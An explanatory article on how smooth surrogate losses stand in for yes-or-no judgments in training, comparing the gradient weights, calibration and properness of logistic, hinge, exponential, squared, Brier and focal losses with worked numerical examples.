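# How the smoothing of discrete judgments into gradients changes the behavior models learn

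## Why can a yes-or-no judgment not be used for training directly?

Machine-learning models receive much of their training signal as discrete judgments. For example, a reviewer marks a conversation as harmful, a rater prefers one of two answers, or a program passes or fails its tests. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot use these judgments directly because it needs a quantity that changes slightly whenever the model changes slightly. Developers therefore replace the judgment with a smooth penalty or objective, called a surrogate. Many surrogates fit the same judgment, and they differ in which training examples change the model most. Some researchers attribute models' overconfidence and neglect of rare cases to the choice of surrogate.

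### Gradient training and the 0-1 loss

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training uses a loss function, which scores the model's output on an example with a single number that is lower when the output is better. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the slope of that average with respect to each parameter. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each adjustment depends only on the slope, so a parameter with a slope of zero does not change.

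Suppose a classifier gives each message a score (or logit), which can be any number, and flags the message as harmful if the score is above zero. The margin equals the score for a harmful message and the negative of the score for a harmless one, so a positive margin means the classifier is right. A harmful message with a score of −0.8 has a margin of −0.8, and the classifier misses it.

The most literal penalty for this mistake is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The loss here is 1, and it is still 1 if training raises the score to −0.7, even though the model has improved slightly. It is 1 for any negative score, whether −0.01 or −50, then drops to 0 when the score crosses zero and stays there. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where no slope exists. Averaging over many messages does not help, because the average is also flat between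 jumps. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the 0-1 loss "useless" for training because gradient descent never leaves its starting point. Minimizing the number of errors directly is also hard without gradients. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), notes that this is NP-hard even for linear prediction rules, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

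### Two ways to obtain a gradient

One solution is to smooth the step, and the standard way is with the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped function that maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at a score of 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.31 at −0.8. If the penalty for the missed message is 1 − σ(score), it falls from 0.69 to 0.67 when the score rises from −0.8 to −0.7. The small improvement now lowers the loss, so gradient descent can use it.

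*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) presents two software libraries that replace hard operations with soft ones, with a setting τ that controls how soft each operation is. For the step function they use σ(score/τ). As τ shrinks toward zero, the curve approaches the original step and its slope disappears almost everywhere. With τ = 1, the missed message at −0.8 has a penalty of 0.69 and a slope of 0.21. With τ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9997, much closer to the true 0-1 loss of 1, but the slope is only 0.003. The libraries also offer a compromise called straight-through estimation, which computes outputs with the hard function but uses the slope of the soft one for the update, so the direction of training still comes from a surrogate.

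An example's gradient weight is the size of the penalty's slope at its score, which determines how strongly the example pushes that score. With the penalty 1 − σ(margin), the message at −0.8 has a weight of 0.21, while a message that the classifier gets badly wrong, at −6, has a weight of only 0.0025. The more common logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), gives the same two messages weights of 0.69 and 0.998. Both penalties fall as the margin rises, but only the logistic loss gives the badly misclassified message more weight than the other.

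The 0-1 loss is at most 1 for any example, however extreme its score. Conventional surrogates often lie above the 0-1 loss everywhere. The hinge loss, for instance, is 1.8 at a margin of −0.8. A low average surrogate loss then guarantees few errors, but a few extreme examples can dominate the total. Whether their influence helps depends on why they are so far off. They may be the cases the model most needs to learn, or they may be mislabeled. *Curriculum Loss* (2019) addresses training data with corrupted labels, and its proposed surrogate is meant to preserve the robustness of the 0-1 loss.

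The alternative to smoothing leaves the judgment alone and samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and those probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters even where the judgment of each output does not. So the probability of a favorable judgment has a usable slope. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the rule, known as the score function estimator or REINFORCE. Write g(y) for the judgment of an output y and p(y) for its probability. Because the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

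gradient of E[g(y)] = E[g(y) × gradient of log p(y)],

where E is the average over outputs sampled from the model. The training program samples outputs, has each one judged, and raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its judgment. It never needs the slope of g, so the judge can be a person or a piece of software whose inner workings are unknown.

A small example shows that the rule works. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and this probability is the sigmoid σ of a single score. A correct sample counts 1 and contributes the slope of log σ, which is 1 − σ = 0.8, while an incorrect sample counts 0 and contributes nothing. One sample in five is correct, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Differentiating the probability directly gives the same number, σ(1 − σ) = 0.16. The two methods can coincide for a single yes-or-no decision, because a classifier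 that flagged messages at random with probability σ(score) would have an expected 0-1 loss of exactly 1 − σ(margin).

With sampling, the model must happen to produce good outputs before it can learn from them. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.001, then 999 samples in 1,000 contribute nothing. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that training on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one. They also show that several popular algorithms maximize different increasing functions of the probability of a correct answer, so choosing an algorithm also means choosing a curve. Davis and Recht doubt that this choice matters much. They compare the dispute over the best algorithm to the older one between logistic and hinge loss, which give similar classifiers with enough data. But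 they concede that the effect is hard to guess when training covers many questions at once.

### Four kinds of judgment

Some judgments apply to a whole text when only a small part of it justifies them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, built at the AI company Anthropic, that watches a language model's inputs and outputs and flags harmful ones. Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but the classifier must output a probability of harm at every token (a word or piece of a word) while the answer is still appearing. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary logistic loss pushes the predicted probability toward 0.5 throughout that opening.

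Raters who compare two answers choose one without grading either. Their choices are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's. The margin of a pair is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the margin is 1 and the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.73. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) plots the gradients of two standard objectives for such data and finds large updates on pairs where the model disagrees with the rater and small ones where it already agrees.

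The judgment can also come from a logical rule. Suppose an invoice is valid only if it has a date and a signature, and a model puts the two conditions at 0.9 and 0.5. The default soft "and" of Paulus and colleagues multiplies them, so the rule holds to degree 0.45. Multiplication is one example of a t-norm, a function that extends "and" from true and false to values in between. When the values are multiplied, the slope for each condition equals the value of the other, so training pushes harder on the signature (0.9) than on the date (0.5).

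In a pass/fail check, software runs a generated program against a set of tests or compares a final answer with the known one. If 4 of 16 sampled programs pass, the estimated solve rate for that problem is 0.25. Developers usually train on such checks by sampling, but they normally smooth labels, comparisons and rules.

### Confidence

A sigmoid turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, but that number can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right. If only four are right, it is overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds its accuracy, here by 0.3.

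The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions in five bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of them are right, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE across all five bins is 0.10. The result depends heavily on the binning, at least in small samples. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE of about 0.18, or 0.24 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the higher bin. The ECE also does not show whether the predictions are overconfident or underconfident.

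The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.33 if it always states 0.9 and 0.24 if it always states 0.6. No other value gives a lower average loss than 0.6, the model's actual accuracy, and a loss with this property is called proper.

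Large calibration gaps occur in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports on a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, trained with a reward only for correct answers. On questions of medium difficulty, its accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.36. On hard questions, accuracy fell to 42.5% and ECE rose to 0.55. These figures imply an average confidence of about 0.99 on the medium questions and 0.97 on the hard ones, so the model's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

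A high ECE after training doesn't prove that the training caused it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured a larger Qwen model before and after the same kind of training. The model's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the type of question it was trained on, where accuracy rose, but increased from 0.40 to 0.46 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Three meanings of neglect

The complaint that a model neglects rare cases can refer to quite different failures, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

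When a classifier misses a rare class, the decision threshold is often at fault. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography data set on which always predicting the majority class gives 97.68% accuracy, slightly more than the roughly 97% of a decision tree. Suppose 23 of 1,000 such scans are positive, and a model gives 60 scans a probability of 0.3 and the rest less than 0.2. If 18 of the 60 are positive, the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.5 it never predicts the rare class. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 18 of the 23 positives without retraining, but also produces 42 false alarms. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) treats the broad effectiveness of this adjustment as already well supported by studies across many data sets.

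A model can also learn a rare class poorly. Suppose it gives every one of the 1,000 scans a probability of 0.023. Its ECE is zero because 2.3% of the scans are positive, but no threshold can separate the positive scans from the rest, so the scores have to improve. Intharah and colleagues list several possible causes besides the imbalance, including class overlap, noisy examples and a shortage of rare examples.

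Training a generative model on pass/fail rewards can also make it stop producing some correct solutions. The reward is the same for every correct answer, so it does nothing to preserve unusual ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 Python problems that each have many valid solutions. Before training on pass/fail rewards, the model solved 73 of them in more than one way. Afterwards, it did so for as few as 22. They attribute the loss to sampling, since the reward itself does not favor concentration. A solution that happens to be common gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. With the 16 samples per problem they used, a solution with a 1% chance per sample appears in about 15% of the groups, and one with a 0.1% chance appears in fewer than 2%. As a solution's probability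 approaches zero, the expected gradient that could restore it also approaches zero.

Developers can miss this kind of loss if they only measure how often the first answer is right. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can raise that figure while lowering pass@k (the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct) for large k. However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a non-trivial fraction of the problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training.

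## How strongly does each penalty weight easy and hard examples?

Gradient weights are slopes, so the penalties' formulas are enough to show which examples produce the largest gradients on their scores. Here, m is the margin and p = σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example with a margin of 3 is easy, because p is 0.95. At a margin of −6, p is 0.0025, so the model is almost certain of the wrong label.

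### Six penalties and their slopes

Logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Its slope is −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m), so the gradient weight is σ(−m), or 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This weight never exceeds 1, however wrong the model is.

Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), falls linearly until the margin m reaches 1 and then stays at zero. Examples with a margin below 1 therefore all have a weight of 1, and those above it have zero weight.

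AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into a stronger one, minimizes exponential loss, exp(−m). The slope of this loss has the same magnitude as the loss itself, so each example's weight is exp(−m), which has no upper limit.

Squared loss on the score is (1 − m)², where m is the margin, and its slope is −2(1 − m). Below a margin of 1, an example's weight grows in proportion to the margin's distance from 1. Above 1, the slope changes sign and training pushes the margin back down.

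The Brier score also squares an error, but the error is in the probability, so the penalty is (1 − p)². The model's score affects this penalty only through the sigmoid, so the weight is the slope of the square, 2(1 − p), times the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which gives 2p(1 − p)². The weight peaks at 0.30, where p is 1/3 and the margin is about −0.7. At more negative margins it falls toward zero because the sigmoid flattens.

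*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for software that finds objects in pictures. Such a detector may check about 100,000 places in one picture, and perhaps one in 1,000 contains an object. To make the many easy background places matter less, the researchers multiplied logistic loss by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is an adjustable exponent. They found that γ = 2 worked best, which makes the loss (1 − p)² log(1/p). Both factors change with the score, so the weight has two terms: (1 − p)³ + 2p(1 − p)² log(1/p).

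| Penalty | Gradient weight | m = −6 | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 − p | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Hinge | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | corner, no slope | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 403 | 20.1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Squared, on the score | size of 2(1 − m) | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4, downward |
| Brier, through a sigmoid | 2p(1 − p)² | 0.005 | 0.086 | 0.250 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
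| Focal, exponent 2 | (1 − p)³ + 2p(1 − p)² log(1/p) | 1.022 | 1.127 | 0.298 | 0.053 | 0.0003 |

Only the proportions within a row matter. Doubling a loss doubles every weight in its row, which has the same effect in plain gradient descent as doubling the size of each training step.

The size of an example's loss can be a poor guide to its weight in training. Lin and colleagues note that at p = 0.9 focal loss is 100 times smaller than logistic loss. Its gradient is only about 35 times smaller, however, because the factor (1 − p)² also falls as p rises, which adds to the slope. This added slope makes focal loss's gradient up to 22% larger than logistic loss's when p is below about 0.30.

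### One batch of 1,000 examples

Suppose a batch contains 990 easy examples at a margin of 3 and 10 badly wrong ones at −6. Under logistic loss, each wrong example has 21 times the weight of an easy one. But the easy examples' weights total 47.0 and the wrong ones' total 10.0, so the wrong examples supply 17.5% of the batch's total weight.

| Penalty | 990 easy examples | 10 wrong examples | Share from the wrong ones |
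|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 47.0 | 10.0 | 17.5% |
| Hinge | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Exponential | 49.3 | 4,034 | 98.8% |
| Squared, on the score | 3,960, downward | 140 | 3.4% |
| Brier, through a sigmoid | 4.24 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.31 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

The term "squared penalty" thus covers two opposite behaviors. Squaring the score error gives a single badly wrong example a very large weight of 14, but it also penalizes easy examples for being too far on the correct side. A margin of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a margin of −1, where the decision is wrong. In this batch, almost 97% of the total weight pulls easy examples back toward a margin of 1. Squaring the probability error doesn't penalize easy examples for large margins, but it gives badly wrong examples almost no weight. An example at a margin of −6 then weighs barely more than one at 3.

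A developer who watches only the average loss would not notice how little the ten wrong examples contribute to the gradient under the Brier score. They account for 82% of the batch's total loss but 1.1% of its gradient weight. The gap is smaller under logistic loss, where they account for 56% of the loss and 17.5% of the weight.

The difference between logistic and focal loss matters more in practice with the imbalance that Lin and colleagues describe. If there are 100 objects at a margin of −6 and 99,900 background places at a margin of 3, the objects supply 2% of the weight under logistic loss and 76% under focal loss. Lin and colleagues found other penalties of a similar shape equally effective, so the exact formula isn't essential.

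These shares all concern scores, but each of a model's parameters affects many scores at once. The push on a parameter is the sum over the batch of each example's weight times the parameter's effect on that example's score, so pushes in opposite directions cancel.

The simplest parameter is a constant that the model adds to every score. Suppose the 990 easy examples are all harmless messages and the 10 wrong ones are harmful messages that the classifier missed. Under logistic loss, the harmless messages push the constant down with a force of 47.0 and the harmful ones push it up with a force of 10.0, so the constant falls and the ten misses get worse. Under focal loss, the constant rises because the downward force is 0.31 and the upward force is 10.2. It also rises under squared loss on the score, because the harmless messages have scores of −3, below their target of −1, and raising the constant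 moves them closer to it.

If instead the easy examples were half harmful and half harmless, their pushes on the constant would cancel under all of these penalties. The ten misses alone would then determine which way the constant moves, even under the Brier score. So examples with a small share of the weight don't always have a small effect on the model.

### Rare cases and wrong labels

A message with a margin of −6 may be a rare kind of attack that the model has never learned to recognize, or a harmless message that a reviewer marked as harmful. Each of these penalties gives it the same weight in both cases because the penalty depends only on the margin.

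Statisticians have traditionally worried that many examples with large errors are outliers, so robust losses, such as the Huber loss, reduce the influence of those examples. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite, since it reduces the influence of examples with small errors. This suits a detector whose hard examples are mostly real objects or confusing backgrounds. If the labels were unreliable, focal loss would concentrate training on the reviewers' mistakes.

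Mislabeled examples pose the greatest risk under exponential loss, where one at a margin of −6 contributes as much gradient as 8,103 correctly labeled examples at a margin of 3. The equivalent number is 21 under logistic loss and about 1.1 under the Brier score. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) suggest that methods such as AdaBoost succeed "not because but in spite of" exponential loss.

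Switching to logistic loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, proved that no convex proper loss is robust to wrong labels. A proper loss rewards reporting the true probability. A convex loss has a slope that never decreases as the margin grows, so an example that becomes more wrong never loses weight. The Brier score through a sigmoid is not convex in the model's score, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its low weight at a margin of −6 protects the model from mislabeled messages, but also slows learning from a real, rare attack that the model gets badly wrong.

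Experiments with paired comparisons of answers or behaviors show that the best penalty shape depends on the data. Alfano and colleagues tested eight existing training objectives on simulated robot tasks, where they knew the true quality of each behavior and could flip some of the comparisons at random. Most objectives performed poorly on noisy or mixed-quality data. An automated search then found better ones for each setting. The new objectives differed mainly in that they kept strengthening the model's preference even after it favored the behavior labeled as better, so they gave easy pairs more weight than a hard-example penalty would.

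### The best score when labels disagree

Penalties also differ in the scores at which training would eventually settle. Suppose that many messages look identical to the model and that reviewers marked 70% of them as harmful. The model must give them all the same score s. The 70% with a "yes" label have a margin of s and push the score up, while the other 30% have a margin of −s and push it down. The pushes balance when

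0.7 × weight at s = 0.3 × weight at −s.

For logistic loss, this gives 0.7 × σ(−s) = 0.3 × σ(s), so s = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Applying a sigmoid to it gives back exactly 0.7.

When 70% of the labels are "yes" (+1) and 30% are "no" (−1), squared loss on the score s is minimized where 0.7 × (1 − s) = 0.3 × (1 + s), which gives s = 0.4. In general, the best score is 2 × (share of "yes" labels) − 1, a linear function of the probability. This score contains the same information as the log-odds, but a developer must add 1 and halve it to recover the probability of 0.7. Treating it as log-odds and applying a sigmoid would give 0.60 instead.

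Under hinge loss, an example's weight jumps between 1 and 0 instead of changing gradually. When the score is between −1 and 1, every example has a weight of 1, so the majority's total weight of 0.7 outweighs the minority's 0.3 and the score rises to 1. Beyond 1, the majority's weight is 0 and the minority brings the score back down. The best score is therefore exactly 1. It would also be 1 if 51% or 99% of the labels were "yes", so the score shows only which label has the majority.

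| Penalty | Best score at 70% "yes" | Best score at 99% "yes" | What the score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 4.60 | Log-odds |
| Brier, through a sigmoid | 0.85 | 4.60 | Log-odds |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 2.30 | Half the log-odds |
| Squared, on the score | 0.40 | 0.98 | A linear function of the probability |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | The majority side |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.32 | 1.71 | Log-odds divided by about 2.7 |

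All six penalties give a positive score whenever most labels are "yes", so they all lead to the correct decision here. They are consistent, which means that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the 0-1 loss, given enough data and a model flexible enough to choose the best score for each kind of input. In this example, enough data means enough conflicting labels to reveal the 70%. Consistency is a weak guarantee because it doesn't cover confidence. When a model has enough parameters to fit every label separately, the differences between penalties can disappear. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) identifies a setting in which logistic, hinge and squared loss produce the same predictor.

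The balance equation also restricts the design of new penalties. Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, works out which differentiable penalties yield a correct probability for a given way of converting scores into probabilities. If the conversion is a sigmoid, the weight at −m must be exp(m) times the weight at m, so an example at −3 must weigh 20.1 times as much as one at 3. Apart from rounding, logistic loss (0.953 to 0.047) and the Brier score (0.086 to 0.0043) both have this ratio in the first table. Under focal loss the ratio is about 3,600.

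In Buzas's equivalent form of this condition, the slope of every such penalty is the slope of logistic loss times a factor that is equal at m and −m. For the Brier score, the factor is 2p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. A designer can reduce the weight of very easy examples, but must reduce the weight of equally extreme mistakes in the same proportion. A penalty that favors hard examples over easy ones more strongly than this allows, as focal loss does, must distort the sigmoid's probabilities.

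### Proper losses

A loss is strictly proper if reporting the true probability, and no other, minimizes its expected value. Let η be the true probability of "yes" and q the model's stated probability. The expected logistic loss is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − η)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above η, so the only minimum is at q = η.

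Small changes to a formula can destroy this property. Buja and colleagues show that a penalty of the form |y − q|^r, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", is proper only when r = 2, which gives the Brier score. With r = 1 and 70% "yes" labels, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which falls steadily as q rises to 1. This absolute error is also the smoothed 0-1 loss, 1 − σ(m), written in terms of probability. So the most direct way to smooth a yes-or-no judgment pushes the model toward a probability of 0 or 1 whenever one label is more common than the other.

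Focal loss errs in the other direction, toward underconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, give the example of 100 identical inputs with 80 positive labels. A prediction of 0.8 minimizes any strictly proper loss, but a prediction of about 0.62 minimizes focal loss with an exponent of 2. The same calculation gives a prediction of 0.58 when the true probability is 0.7, and 0.85 when it is 0.99. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss with any exponent above zero is consistent but not strictly proper. They also proved that when the prediction that minimizes focal loss gives the top class a probability between 0.5 and 1, that probability is below the true one, apart from special cases such as a tie.

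Developers can still recover the true probability from the focal prediction, using a formula derived by Charoenphakdee and colleagues. Komisarenko and Kull showed that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss combined with a fixed transformation that raises confidence. For two classes, this transformation is very close to multiplying the score by a constant, roughly 2.7 when the exponent is 2. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) found that several other losses that look improper become strictly proper once the developer converts scores into probabilities in the right way. The objection that focal loss is not proper therefore applies only when developers read the usual sigmoid output as a probability. With hinge loss, no conversion can recover the true probability, because the best score is 1 whether that probability is 51% or 99%.

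With more than two classes, the distortion is less predictable. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) proves that focal loss raises mid-range probabilities and lowers high ones. With four or more classes, it can also lower very small ones, which never happens with two. Suppose nine classes each have a probability of 11.1% and a tenth has 0.1%. With an exponent of 2, the prediction that minimizes focal loss gives the tenth class about 0.083%, so a penalty intended to help rare classes makes the model underestimate this one. A large enough exponent removes the effect, but it also pushes all the predictions toward equality.

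Shah and colleagues checked their formula on a small neural network that had to recognize the digit 1 from two coarse features of 60,000 handwritten images, 53,258 of which showed other digits. With an exponent of 1, the network's probabilities differed from the predicted minimizer by at most 0.017. The features had only 16 possible combinations, so the network had many examples of each and could come close to the minimum. Large networks rarely face such a simple problem, and a penalty may affect their confidence differently. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that researchers have reported better calibration both from focal loss and from inverse focal loss, which favors easy examples.

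### Proper losses as mixtures of decision thresholds

Logistic loss and the Brier score are both proper, but they weight the ten wrong examples in the batch very differently. An older result from statistics explains the difference.

Suppose a moderator flags a message whenever its stated probability of harm exceeds a threshold c. Let a false alarm have a loss of c and a missed harmful message a loss of 1 − c. If the true probability is η, the average loss is (1 − η)c from flagging the message and η(1 − c) from ignoring it. The two are equal when η = c, so c is the best threshold for these losses. With c = 0.2, the loss from a miss is four times the loss from a false alarm.

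A model's developer may not know which threshold its users will choose, but can add up the losses over all thresholds. Suppose the model gives a harmful message a probability of 0.7. Users with a threshold below 0.7 flag it correctly. Users with a higher threshold c miss it, with a loss of 1 − c each. If every threshold has equal weight, the total loss is the area of a triangle, 0.3 × 0.3/2 = 0.045, which is half the Brier score of 0.09. For a harmless message with the same probability, users with a threshold c below 0.7 raise a false alarm, with a loss of c each. The total is 0.7 × 0.7/2 = 0.245, which is half the Brier score of 0.49.

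Giving the thresholds different weights produces other proper losses. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the total for the harmful message is log(1/0.7) = 0.36, which is its logistic loss. Putting all the weight on c = 0.5 gives the 0-1 loss, apart from a constant factor. Essentially every proper loss for two classes is such a mixture. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this assumes users set the best threshold for their costs. Buja and colleagues credit the first version of the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and a later one to Savage in 1971. Schervish gave the most general form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Vernet, Williamson and Reid, 2011) showed that the result does not extend to more than two classes.

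Philosophers use the theorem too. Levinstein explains it as a way to put a practical value on a degree of belief by averaging over the good and bad decisions someone might base on it.

The weight a penalty gives each threshold determines which errors in probability it penalizes most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas logistic loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. Suppose 1% of a certain kind of message is harmful. Predicting 0.1% instead of 1% adds 0.014 to the expected logistic loss and 0.00008 to the expected Brier score. If the true share is 50%, predicting 55% adds 0.005 to the expected logistic loss and 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Logistic loss therefore penalizes understating the rare harm almost three times as much as the error near 50%, while the Brier score penalizes the error near 50% about 31 times as much as understating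 the rare harm.

Savage's version of the theorem describes proper losses with a curve that shows, for each true probability η, the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve. For the Brier score, this curve is η(1 − η), which peaks at 0.5. Savage showed that a loss is proper if the curve never bends upward and the expected loss of reporting q lies on the straight line that touches the curve at q. The earlier model, which is right 60% of the time, gets an average Brier score of 0.33 if it always states 0.9, and this is the height at 0.6 of the line that touches the curve at 0.9. As Reid and Williamson explain, the curvature at each point is the weight on that threshold. The Brier score's curve bends equally everywhere, while the curve for logistic loss bends most sharply near 0 and 1.

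The threshold weights also explain the gradient weights. Buja and colleagues show that the gradient on a score is the product of the error in the probability, the weight on the threshold at q, and the slope of the function that converts scores into probabilities. For a sigmoid, that slope is q(1 − q). In logistic loss, the threshold weight 1/(q(1 − q)) cancels the slope and leaves only the error, so a badly wrong example keeps a weight near 1. The Brier score's threshold weight is constant, so the slope remains and the gradient vanishes where the sigmoid is flat. If the model outputs the probability directly, the slope is constant and the gradient grows with the error. This is why squaring has opposite effects on scores and on probabilities.

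Buja and colleagues propose choosing the threshold weights to match the decision. If missing a harmful message is three times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant threshold is 0.25, and a developer can use a proper loss whose weight is concentrated around it. Their family of losses includes logistic loss and the Brier score. As the weight becomes more concentrated, the loss approaches a pure yes-or-no penalty at the chosen threshold, but its slope elsewhere shrinks. Buja and colleagues expect simple models, such as linear ones, to benefit more than flexible ones because simple models cannot get every probability right.

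## Do penalties differ once a model can fit every example?

Several theorems and experiments support the view that the choice of penalty hardly matters once a model can fit every example, but only under conditions that often fail in practice. A penalty determines which errors a model makes in order to avoid others, and a model that can get every example right has no errors to trade off. The penalty might then affect the course of training but not the model's final decisions. Buja and colleagues similarly expected a tailored penalty to help flexible models less than simple ones, and a model that can fit every example is the extreme case.

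### What consistency guarantees

The most general argument that penalties are interchangeable is that many of them are consistent, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proved that a convex penalty is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of 0 and has a negative slope there. Logistic, hinge, exponential and squared loss all meet this condition.

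A penalty with a corner at 0 can keep a model from reaching a decision. Suppose the penalty is exp(−m) for positive margins and exp(−2m) for negative ones, so it falls twice as steeply just below 0 as just above. If 60% of the labels for an input are "yes", raising the score slightly from 0 lowers the majority's loss at a rate of 0.6 × 1 but raises the minority's at a rate of 0.4 × 2, so the total loss rises. Lowering the score also raises the total loss, so the best score is exactly 0 and the model reaches no decision. The same happens for any share of "yes" labels between one third and two thirds.

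Bartlett and colleagues also worked out how many extra errors can remain when training stops slightly short of the minimum. The excess loss is how far the average surrogate loss is above its lowest possible value, and the excess error is how far the error rate is above its own lowest value. The excess error is at most the excess loss under hinge loss, and at most the square root of the excess loss under squared loss. An excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 1 percentage point of extra errors under hinge loss, 10 under squared loss and 14 under exponential loss.

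Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that the square-root relationship holds for essentially all smooth convex penalties. In the worst case, training must reduce the excess loss to about a hundredth to reduce the excess error to a tenth. Bartlett and colleagues derived tighter limits for problems in which few inputs have almost evenly divided labels.

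### Gradient descent on separable data

Consistency relies on many labels for each kind of input, but large models often have only one label per training input and enough parameters to fit every label. The data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every example a positive margin. In a linear model, doubling those parameters doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so no finite scores minimize the loss.

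Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this case, gradient descent makes a linear model's parameters grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. They also proved that the direction of the parameters, which alone determines the model's decisions, approaches the maximum-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of the parameters.

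The gradient weights explain this tendency. Suppose two examples have margins of s and 2s. When s is 1, their logistic weights are 0.27 and 0.12. When s reaches 5, the weights are 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the example with the smaller margin has almost 150 times the influence. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction.

The support vector machine, a classical method built on hinge loss, arrives at the same direction by finding the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1. Exponential loss also leads to this direction, even though it gives an example at a margin of −6 about 400 times the weight that logistic loss does. Once every margin is positive, the shape of the penalty at negative margins no longer matters.

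But Soudry and colleagues cite later work in which penalties that flatten more slowly, as a power of the margin, did not lead to the maximum-margin solution. The optimizer can also affect the solution. In their own experiment, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, separated the training data but converged to a different direction.

### When squared loss gives the same answer

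Muthukumar and colleagues showed that squared loss on the score can produce the same linear model as a support vector machine, even though only squared loss penalizes margins above 1. This happens when the features are random, normally distributed, and numerous enough that the support vector machine gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. Squared loss is zero at these margins, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest parameters that achieve them, which are also the support vector machine's parameters. Gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the same direction, although its scores keep growing.

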